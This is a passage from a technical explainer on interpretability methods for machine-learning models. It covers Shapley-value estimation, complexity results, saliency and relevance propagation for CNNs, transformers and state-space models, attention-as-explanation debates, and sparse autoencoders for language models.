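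LIME gives the most weight to the altered inputs closest to the original, so its coefficients depend heavily on how wide an area counts as close. Suppose LIME varies only the applicant's debt, spreading its samples evenly around 15. With the lender's tree, the fitted slopes would be:

| Range of debts sampled | Extra risk per thousand dollars |
|---|---|
| 13 to 17 | 0 points |
| 10 to 20 | 4.8 points |
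| 5 to 25 | 3.4 points |

The prediction jumps from 10% to 60% when debt passes 12. The narrowest range misses the jump, and the wider ones spread it over different distances. Each of the three slopes describes the tree correctly within its range, but a reader who sees only the slope from the narrowest range would conclude that debt doesn't matter.

KernelSHAP removes this choice by estimating Shapley values. It picks sets of inputs to keep, fills in the others from background cases and records the model's average output for each set. It then fits a weighted linear regression in which each variable shows whether an input was kept. The weights are designed so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if every possible set is included.

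If half of all borrowers earn less than 45, filling in values from background cases gives the same four predictions for the lender's tree as before, of 22, 40, 30 and 60. The regression has to match the first and last exactly, so its two coefficients must add up to 38. Debt alone adds 18 and income alone adds 8, for a total of 26, which is 12 too few. The best fit splits the missing 12 equally, giving coefficients of 24 for debt and 14 for income.

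With many inputs, KernelSHAP can include only a random sample of the subsets, so running it twice on the same applicant can give different attributions. As with other random sampling, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Lundberg and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and another sampling method ten times on each task, and found that they had to increase the number of samples in proportion to the number of inputs to keep the variation between runs steady. LIME also samples at random, so its explanations can change between runs.

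Both methods can produce impossible inputs. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a patient with anaemia whose hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, is normal. No training case shows what the model should predict there, so an attribution may reflect behaviour that no real patient will trigger. A dishonest lender could even build a model that uses a forbidden input for real applicants but ignores it when it detects an unrealistic combination of inputs. Filling in missing values from the correlations in the data produces more realistic cases, but Lundberg and colleagues point out that it makes methods more likely to credit correlated inputs. The same problem separates interventional from conditional values.

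### Which questions are hard for which models

Complexity theory offers evidence that some models have no fast, exact algorithm like TreeSHAP and therefore need approximation. Theorists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size.

For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows an easy way to find one. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all the others. The same is true of counterexamples for a coNP-complete problem: they are easy to check, but nobody knows an easy way to find them. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as any problem in NP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed solution means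 ruling out a huge number of counterexamples.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to explanations in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. One problem they studied is finding the fewest input changes that reverse a decision, a form of counterfactual explanation. Another is finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest inputs that guarantee the decision whatever the others are, as income and debt did in the anchor for the lender's original formula.

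The table combines their results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues and of two later papers, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025). The Shapley columns assume that inputs are independent, which makes interventional and conditional values the same. The score is the number a model computes before applying any cut-off.

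| Model | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient reason | Shapley values of the score | Shapley values of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy | Easy | Easy | #P-complete |
| One decision tree | Easy | NP-complete | Easy | Easy |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Easy | #P-hard |
| Additive, with smooth curves | Easy | Easy | Easy | #P-complete |
| Additive, with neural-network curves | NP-complete | coNP-hard | #P-complete | #P-complete |
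| Neural network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Neural networks are hard to explain for every kind of explanation in the table, and no model family is easy for all of them. Linear models are easier to explain than single trees for some kinds and harder for others.

The row for additive models with neural-network curves applies when inputs can take any value in a range. If each input has only a short list of possible values, a computer can tabulate every curve, and the row for smooth curves applies instead. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz also put explainable boosting machines in this harder group, which seems to conflict with Van den Broeck and colleagues' result that Shapley values are easy to compute for sums of trees. The apparent conflict matters little in practice because the usual software sorts each input into a fixed set of bins before training.

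### Where simple models turn out to be hard

For logistic regression, the work needed to compute Shapley values depends on whether the output is expressed as log-odds or as a probability. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so their Shapley values take one multiplication per input. In the last section's example, the refused applicant's log-odds of default were −1, compared with −2.65 for the average applicant. Debt accounts for 0.75 of that 1.65 difference, regardless of the order in which the inputs are added. But the extra debt raises the probability of default by 6 percentage points if it is added first and 12 if it is added last, because the curve that turns log-odds into probability gets steeper over this range. Debt's effect on the probability therefore depends on which other inputs are already known, so the calculation must again consider subsets of the inputs.

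Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing these values is #P-hard. They first showed that, for independent inputs, computing a model's Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing its average output. One direction is simple because the Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so the average can be calculated from them.

The average output of a linear formula is the formula applied to the average inputs, and the average output of a tree is a sum over its leaves. But a very steep logistic curve is almost a step from 0 to 1, so averaging it over all inputs amounts to counting how many combinations of weights exceed a threshold, which is a well-known hard problem.

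The same distinction applies to tree ensembles. Marzouk and colleagues point out that exact Shapley values are feasible for a forest that averages its trees' scores but intractable for one that takes a majority vote. Even baseline Shapley values, the simplest kind, are NP-hard to compute for voting forests. A designer who wants exact attributions should therefore explain the average or the log-odds rather than the vote.

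A single tree poses a different difficulty. For each path to the opposite decision, a sufficient reason must include at least one input that rules out that path. One input may rule out several paths, and the hard part is finding the fewest inputs that together rule out all of them. It is easy to check whether a given set is sufficient, or to find a sufficient set from which no input can be removed, but that set may not be the smallest.

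Combining simple models makes them harder to explain exactly. Bassan, Amir and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change that alters a prediction is NP-complete for an ensemble of just two linear classifiers, and that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five. Shrinking the individual models to a constant size doesn't remove this difficulty. Limiting the number of trees does help. When that number is fixed, every explanation they studied except the smallest sufficient reason can be computed in polynomial time. Their algorithms take roughly m^k steps for k trees with m leaves each, so five trees with 16 leaves need about a million steps, but a hundred such trees need more than 10^120. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

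When inputs are correlated, exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a very simple model. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a function that returns one of its inputs, when all the other inputs depend on that one. Computing its conditional Shapley values is NP-hard, because each subset of the other inputs reveals a different amount about the input the function returns. Computing conditional values is also #P-hard when the distribution is the table of training data, so path-dependent TreeSHAP can't be modified to give them exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. Marzouk and colleagues show that interventional and baseline values remain easy to compute for linear regression, trees and averaged ensembles, even under many distributions with correlated inputs.

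Interactions between inputs remove some of the advantages of additive models. For a purely additive neural network, the number of calls to a verifier needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only linearly with the number of inputs. A verifier is a program that proves whether a network keeps the same output over a range of input values. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that once the network's terms can each take several inputs, the problem is as hard as for an ordinary neural network. Their proof applies to terms of some fixed size and doesn't establish that two inputs per term are enough to make the problem this hard.

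There are two ways to recover an efficient method. One requires few overlaps between terms. The other uses a stricter definition of a sufficient reason, which evaluates each term at its own worst case, even if the same input then takes different values in different terms. For example, suppose x2 is free to vary and appears in two terms. When x2 = 0 the terms are −2 and 3, and when x2 = 1 they are 3 and −2, so the total is always 1 and the decision never changes. The stricter definition allows x2 to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other. The total is then −4, which would change the decision, so this definition rejects the explanation. Any explanation that passes is still guaranteed to be sufficient, though it may include more inputs than necessary. On nine benchmarks, the two methods gave much smaller explanations than standard algorithms.

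### What hardness means in practice

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm, including any version of KernelSHAP, can give exact answers in polynomial time for every model in one of the hard classes. This limit doesn't determine how long a particular model would take to explain. The lender's three inputs have eight subsets, and twenty inputs have about a million, which a computer can go through if the model runs quickly. Programs that solve logic puzzles, optimisation problems and verification tasks also handle many practical cases that are hard in theory.

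Rounding a linear classifier's weights to small whole numbers also makes it feasible to compute Shapley values for its decisions, because an algorithm can keep a count for each possible total instead of each combination of inputs. The points-based models that Rudin recommends have such weights. Computing the exact share of inputs that a model accepts is equally hard for linear classifiers and neural networks. Barceló and colleagues add that this share can be approximated quickly to any chosen accuracy for linear classifiers but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks.

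P versus NP is still open, so the NP-hardness results are still meaningful. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Any lower bound on the time needed to compute explanations that assumed this hypothesis is now unsupported.

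This also affects how to read the "exponential" gaps that these papers often claim. NP-hardness, together with P ≠ NP, shows only that the time grows faster than any polynomial, which is a weaker claim than exponential growth. Some of the finer results on tree ensembles rest on a separate conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this conjecture, so the hypothesis's refutation removes an important argument for the conjecture but doesn't disprove it.

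Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability, since most definitions of interpretability depend on human understanding. A tree with a million leaves counts as easy in most columns of the table because complexity is measured relative to the model's size, but nobody could read it. A loan officer can work through a logistic regression with five inputs by hand, even though it belongs to a hard class.

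## Why does each kind of neural network need its own way of tracing outputs to inputs?

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most neural networks, so designers usually trace a prediction back through the network one layer at a time. Different types of layers do different arithmetic, so a method that divides credit sensibly in one type can lose credit or count it twice in another. A new architecture therefore often needs new rules.

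### Gradients and their limits

The simplest saliency maps, which show the output's gradient for each pixel, describe only the effect of tiny changes. The effect of removing an input can be very different. Suppose a network computes:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, the lender's "heavy debt for the income" neuron is inactive for an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15, so its gradient is zero, although a debt of 19 would activate it.

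Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, doesn't help here because the product is also zero. Integrated Gradients does help. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give its definition. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the line

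With a baseline of 0, the gradient of f is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

In deep networks, gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical images, so maps made from them look noisy. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the maps of many copies of the image, each with small random changes. Guided backpropagation instead sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the activation functions, which gives much sharper maps.

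### Class activation maps

A convolutional network, the classic architecture for images, slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each one responds at each location. Each filter's grid of responses is called a channel. Channels in later layers respond to complex patterns, such as whiskers, and still show roughly where they appear.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to show which regions of an image support a class. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), needs a network that ends in two particular steps. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over all locations, and a linear layer then computes the class scores. If A_k is channel k and w_k is its weight for the class:

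score = sum over k of w_k × (average of A_k over locations)

Averages and weighted sums can swap places, so this is the same as:

score = average over locations of (sum over k of w_k × A_k)

The sum in the second set of brackets has one value for each location, and these values form the map. Suppose a tiny network has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, one for whiskers and one for grass, with weights of 3 and −1 for the class "cat":

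| Location | Whiskers | Grass | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, which is also the average of the map. The evidence for a cat is all in the top left.

If the network has another hidden layer between the pooling and the scores, no single weight connects a channel to a class, so the derivation fails. Zhou and colleagues had to remove such layers from existing networks and retrain them. This raised VGGnet's error rate from 31.2% to 33.4% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its rate down to 44.9%.

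Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, avoids the retraining. In place of the missing weight it uses a gradient, averaged over locations:

α_k = average over locations of the gradient of the score with respect to A_k

map = sum over k of α_k × A_k, with negatives set to zero

In the cat network, the gradient at each location is the channel's weight divided by four, so α is 0.75 for whiskers and −0.25 for grass. The map has the same shape as before, apart from the negatives. But Grad-CAM also works on convolutional networks that end differently, including networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture.

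*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that the averaging step can mislead. Suppose another network skips the pooling and gives the grass channel a separate weight at each location: 4, 3, 3 and −2. With the activations in the table, the true contributions are 0, 6, 6 and −8. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 2 and produces 0, 4, 4 and 8, so it marks the bottom right as the strongest evidence for the class even though that location lowered the score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives the true contributions. Draelos and Carin prove this for networks whose convolutional layers feed a single linear layer, so HiResCAM's guarantee also depends on the architecture.

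### Passing relevance back through the layers

Class activation maps trace an output back through only the last layers of a network, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, traces it all the way to the input. LRP divides the output score, which it calls relevance, among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Under its conservation rule, each layer's relevance must add up to the same total, so every attribution is a share of the original score.

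For a linear layer, each neuron divides its relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed:

R_i = sum over j of [x_i × w_ij / (z_j + ε)] × R_j

z_j is the sum of all the contributions to neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For the refused applicant, debt contributes 15 to the "heavy debt" neuron and income contributes −12, for a total of 3. If the neuron receives a relevance of 6, debt gets 30 and income gets −24, which add up to 6.

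An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through it. With only these two rules, LRP has no advantage over simpler methods on many networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that LRP gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input when activation functions only replace negatives with zero and there are no constant terms. LRP becomes more useful when designers choose other rules for particular layers. For example, the γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions.

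Batch normalization complicates tracing outputs to inputs. It rescales each channel using an average and a spread measured during training, then applies a learned scale and shift. These numbers are constant after training, so the step is a linear operation that designers can merge into the neighbouring convolution without changing any output. If they don't, the explanation can be wrong. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a convolution, and batch normalization with a negative scale turns the total of 4 into 5 − 4 = 1. A rule that favours positive contributions would credit the first input, even though it lowered the final output. After merging, the contributions are −6 and 2, plus a constant of 5, and the same rule credits the second input.

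### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

Transformers contain three operations that the older rules handle badly. Layer normalization divides each token's vector by the spread of its values. Doubling every number in the vector would leave the result unchanged, so the gradient times the input adds up to almost nothing, and nearly all the relevance disappears. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified this layer and the attention heads as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the divisor as a constant and lets relevance pass through. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so all of a head's relevance goes to the values, the information the head takes from each token.

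Tracing relevance only through the values in an attention head ignores how the model arrived at the attention weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) traces relevance through the weights as well. An attention head multiplies each weight by a value. If these are 0.5 and 8, their product is 4, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 4 for both, or 8 in total. AttnLRP corrects this double counting by halving each factor's relevance to 2.

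The remaining operation is softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. For a score x_i that produces the weight s_i, the rule is:

relevance of x_i = x_i × (R_i − s_i × sum of all R_j)

R_i is the relevance that reaches weight i. Softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. The rule assigns the relevance of that part to a constant.

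Achtibat and colleagues tested their method by deleting inputs from most to least relevant, and then in reverse. If the attributions are faithful, the model's output should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two curves. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
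|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP (γ-rule for images) | 6.06 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP (γ-rule for images) | 6.19 | 10.93 |

On images, the γ-rule made most of the difference, since CP-LRP scored only 2.53 without it. On text, the new attention rules mattered more.

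Because AttnLRP passes relevance through every layer, it can also rank neurons by their relevance to the output. When the language model Phi-1.5 produced "Arctic" to complete a sentence about where the ice bear lives, AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron that responds to text about cold. After researchers switched that neuron off and amplified a neuron for sweets, the model's completion placed ice bears in a candy store.

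Later work found problems with these rules. *Revisiting LRP* notes that earlier methods ignored positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens in a transformer, and so lost some relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the relevance scores from AttnLRP's rule for products depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 from the left, the three numbers get relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 either way, and setting any of the three numbers to zero would make it zero.

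You and colleagues also compared attributions with the effect of removing one word at a time from film reviews. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, so leaving out softmax helped. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But AttnLRP did slightly better on the deletion test for short reviews, so the choice of test partly determines which method looks more faithful. These experiments used BERT, a fairly small and old transformer.

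*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method meant to avoid writing new rules for each architecture. The software that computes a network's gradients records each elementary operation, such as an addition, as the network runs. DynamicLRP applies its rules to these operations instead of to whole layers, so a new architecture should need a new rule only when it uses an operation that the existing rules don't cover. The objection raised by You et al. would probably still apply, because the record reflects the order of multiplication.

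*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to measure how relevant each token is in models that process both text and images.

### Can people read attention weights as explanations?

Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). These weights are appealing because the model already computes them and they appear to show which inputs mattered. The researchers studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with an attention layer on top. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction.

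Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one prediction at a time does not produce a model that anyone could have trained. They found it harder to get similar predictions from different attention weights when they trained complete models to do so. On some datasets, a model that gave every word equal weight did about as well, so the learned weights could not explain much there. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task and on whether the user wants the only explanation or a plausible one.

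Later evidence mostly supports reading attention weights as showing where a head takes information from, but not how much that information affects the output. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The weights also leave out the MLP layers and are the same whichever output a person wants to explain. Attention rollout did worse than random deletion on LLaMA 2, but adding gradients made it competitive. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses raw attention, averaged over all layers and heads, as its simplest baseline.

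Vision transformers treat patches of an image as tokens, and their attention maps often had bright specks on blank sky or walls. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that these patches had unusually large activations and held information about the whole image. The models were apparently using uninformative patches as storage. Training the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, gave them another place to store this information, and the specks disappeared. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues got a similar result without retraining by moving the large activations to an extra token. The specks accurately showed the attention weights, but people reading the maps wrongly assumed that a token in a late layer still describes its own patch of the image. Interpreting other maps drawn from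 late layers relies on the same assumption.

### State-space models and graph networks

State-space models read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it, h:

h_t = A_t × h_(t−1) + B_t × x_t

y_t = C_t × h_t

In Mamba, the best-known recent design, A, B and C depend on the input, which lets the model keep some information and discard the rest. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) checked each component for conservation and found three that violated it.

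The first was the activation function, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on that input. The second was the update of the summary, because A, B and C change with the token. In both cases, the researchers held the input-dependent factors constant while tracing relevance backwards. The third was a gate that multiplies two computed numbers. This doubles the relevance, as in attention, so they halved it.

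On an image model, the complete method scored 4.72 on a deletion test like the one above. It scored only 0.14 without the correction to the summary's update, 4.02 without the correction for the gate, and 4.62 without the correction for the activation function. An earlier version of LRP, with none of these corrections, scored 2.55. The complete method also showed that one of the model's predictions relied partly on a watermark in Chinese.

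Graph neural networks take as input a set of nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer updates every node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, so after three layers, the prediction for a node can depend only on nodes within three links of it. Scoring nodes one by one would leave out the links, and a chemist usually wants to know which group of connected atoms mattered.

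GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore produces a small subgraph. It gives each link a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much information passes along it, then adjusts these numbers to minimise:

−log(probability of the original prediction) + penalty for the size of the subgraph

The links that keep high values form the explanation, and a similar set of numbers selects the node features. These values must be optimised separately for every prediction, and links that are only partly kept produce graphs unlike any in the training data.

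The designers tested the explanation method on artificial graphs. They had attached small house-shaped groups of nodes to these graphs, so they knew which subgraph determined the right answer. But a network might recognise a house from only three of its nodes. A faithful explanation would then highlight only those three, and would score worse than one that highlighted the whole house.

### Testing the maps

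Adebayo and colleagues showed that it is unsafe to judge saliency maps by how sensible they look, as people once largely did. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. If a map explains what the network has learned, this should change it. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, and from a method combining it with Grad-CAM, barely did. These sharp maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model.

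In another test, networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits or clothing, yet guided backpropagation still plausibly highlighted most of a digit. In both tests, the signs of the attributions from Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input changed, but the outline of the object remained visible because both methods multiply by the input.

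Later papers found limits to what these checks can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps of meaningless noise easily score well, since they change whenever the network does. It also found that channels with large activations tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map should change only partly. The checks can therefore detect a map that doesn't depend on the model, but they can't rank the maps that pass.

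Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly, but a photograph with grey squares in place of its important pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may fall because the picture looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and then training a new network. If accuracy stays high, the deleted pixels were not essential. By this test, several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. However, the new network may learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so the results are better evidence about the data than about the original model.

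A more recent approach is to train the model to handle missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in hidden tokens. During training it regularly sees a special token that means "no information here", so researchers can replace a word with this token without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. The approach requires control over training, so it can't improve tests of existing models.

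Benchmarks with known answers avoid some of these problems. Achtibat and colleagues used questions whose answers appear in a given passage, and counted how often the token with the highest attribution was part of the answer. For the language model Mixtral 8x7B, it was part of the answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP, compared with 56% for the gradient times the input, 50% for CP-LRP and 5% for attention rollout. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and checked whether their method pointed to the passkey when the model recalled it.

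The passkey test is the cleaner of the two because the model can't get the answer from anywhere else. In an ordinary passage, the researchers know where the answer is but only assume that the model used it, since the model might have relied on surrounding words or on facts from its training.

### Image networks with built-in attributions

Prototype networks, which Rudin recommends for images, supply their own attributions. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced the standard version in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The network compares each region of a photograph with a set of learned prototypes, such as the head of a particular bird. If d is the distance between the vectors for a region and a prototype:

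similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is about 0.7 when d = 1 and 9.2 for an exact match. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes each class score as a weighted sum of these values. During training, the designers periodically replace each prototype with the vector of the closest region in a training image, so they can show users a real picture of it. Accuracy on bird photographs fell by at most a few percentage points, and combining several such networks recovered much of the loss.

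The weighted sum is easy to follow, but the similarities are harder to interpret. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that noise too faint for people to notice, or ordinary image compression, could greatly change which regions matched. Two patches may also match in colour, shape or texture, and the network doesn't indicate which. The highlighted patch may not contain all the evidence, because a region's vector can depend on much of the photograph.

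B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, instead replace the weighted sum inside each neuron. Gao and colleagues give the formula:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖ŵ‖ × ‖x‖ × |c(x, ŵ)|^B × sgn(c(x, ŵ))

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, c is the cosine of the angle between the weight and input vectors, and sgn is the sign of c. When B = 1, the output is an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose B = 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. A neuron with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, instead of the 3 that an ordinary weighted sum gives. A neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs the full 5. A neuron can therefore respond strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, and training pushes them to do so.

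For any one image, the first neuron's output equals a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0), since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Every layer's outputs are weighted sums in the same way, so the whole network reduces to a single matrix multiplied by the image. This matrix shows how much each pixel contributes to the class score, and the contributions add up exactly to that score. Ordinary networks without constant terms reduce in a similar way, but their matrices look like noise, whereas those of B-cos networks tend to resemble the object.

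Böhle and colleagues found that B-cos versions of standard image networks lost little accuracy, although a higher B can reduce it further. The exact sum describes how the network scored a particular image, but because the matrix depends on that image, it does not reliably predict how the score would change if someone removed part of the image. Gao and colleagues report that researchers extended the method to language models in 2025 by modifying and fine-tuning pretrained ones. This approach requires the model's weights and some further training, but not training from scratch.

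## How are large language models taken apart after training?

Methods such as AttnLRP can show which words in a prompt affected a language model's next token, but not what the model did with them. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". An attribution would probably credit "capital" and "Dallas". It could look the same whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution can't include "Texas" because it only covers words in the prompt.

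Long answers make this worse, because each token has its own attribution and much of that attribution goes to words the model has just generated.

Researchers therefore look for the intermediate steps in the model's activations. They started with individual neurons, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Superposition became the leading explanation, and researchers designed a series of tools to undo it.

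### Three features in two dimensions

A feature here means a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Under superposition, each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are currently active. Suppose a layer has room for only two numbers but has to store three features. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

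A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read how active a feature is, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. The −0.5 is interference, because a feature that is absent should read 0. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, can remove it:

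| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its reading is accurate. When two are active, each takes 0.5 off the other's reading, so both appear at half strength. When three are active, they cancel out, and the next layer receives the same input as if none were active.

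These errors matter little if the features rarely occur together. If each one is independently active in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in about 3 texts out of 10,000. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022, in Anthropic's online research series *Transformer Circuits Thread*) studied small networks that pack features together in this way. Real models have vectors with thousands of numbers, which leave room for far more directions that interfere little with each other.

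Someone who examined only the layer's second number would see it rise for B and fall for C, two properties that may be unrelated. The layer still contains the features, but not in the individual numbers where people first looked for them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the original features. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

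f = ReLU(W × h + b)

ĥ = sum over i of f_i × d_i, plus a constant

Training adjusts the weights W, the constants b and the directions d_i to minimise:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × sum over i of f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The directions d_i form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than h has numbers.

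The two-dimensional example shows why the penalty is necessary. The vector (0.5, 0.87) equals A + B, but it also equals 2A + 2B + C, because the three directions add up to zero. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

In this example, no choice of W and b gives correct readings for every combination of A, B and C, even though the dictionary is right. For A to read as 1 whether or not B or C is present, the encoder's weights for A would have to give zero along the directions of both B and C. In two dimensions, only all-zero weights do this, and they can't detect A either.

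Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what those passages have in common. A good label should also predict where the feature will activate in new text. Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

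### From features to graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the features at one layer produce those at the next. An MLP layer lies in between, and its effect on any one feature depends on the others. A transcoder replaces that layer with something easier to follow. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP layer's input x and learns to predict its output m(x):

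‖m(x) − predicted output‖² + λ × sum over i of f_i

Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another to it, so researchers can calculate its effect on a later feature directly. If a feature's activation is 2, and the direction it writes has a dot product of 0.6 with the direction a later feature reads, it adds 1.2 to the later feature's input.

An attribution graph collects these effects for a single prompt. It has a node for each input token, active feature and candidate output token, and each link shows how much one node contributed to another. Other nodes represent the part of each layer's output that the transcoder did not reproduce. Researchers usually remove the weakest nodes and group similar features by hand before reading the graph.

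| Tool | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point in the model | How the layers compute them |
| Transcoder | The computation of an MLP layer | Attention |
| Attribution graph | MLP layers and the information that attention carries, for one prompt | How the attention weights arise |

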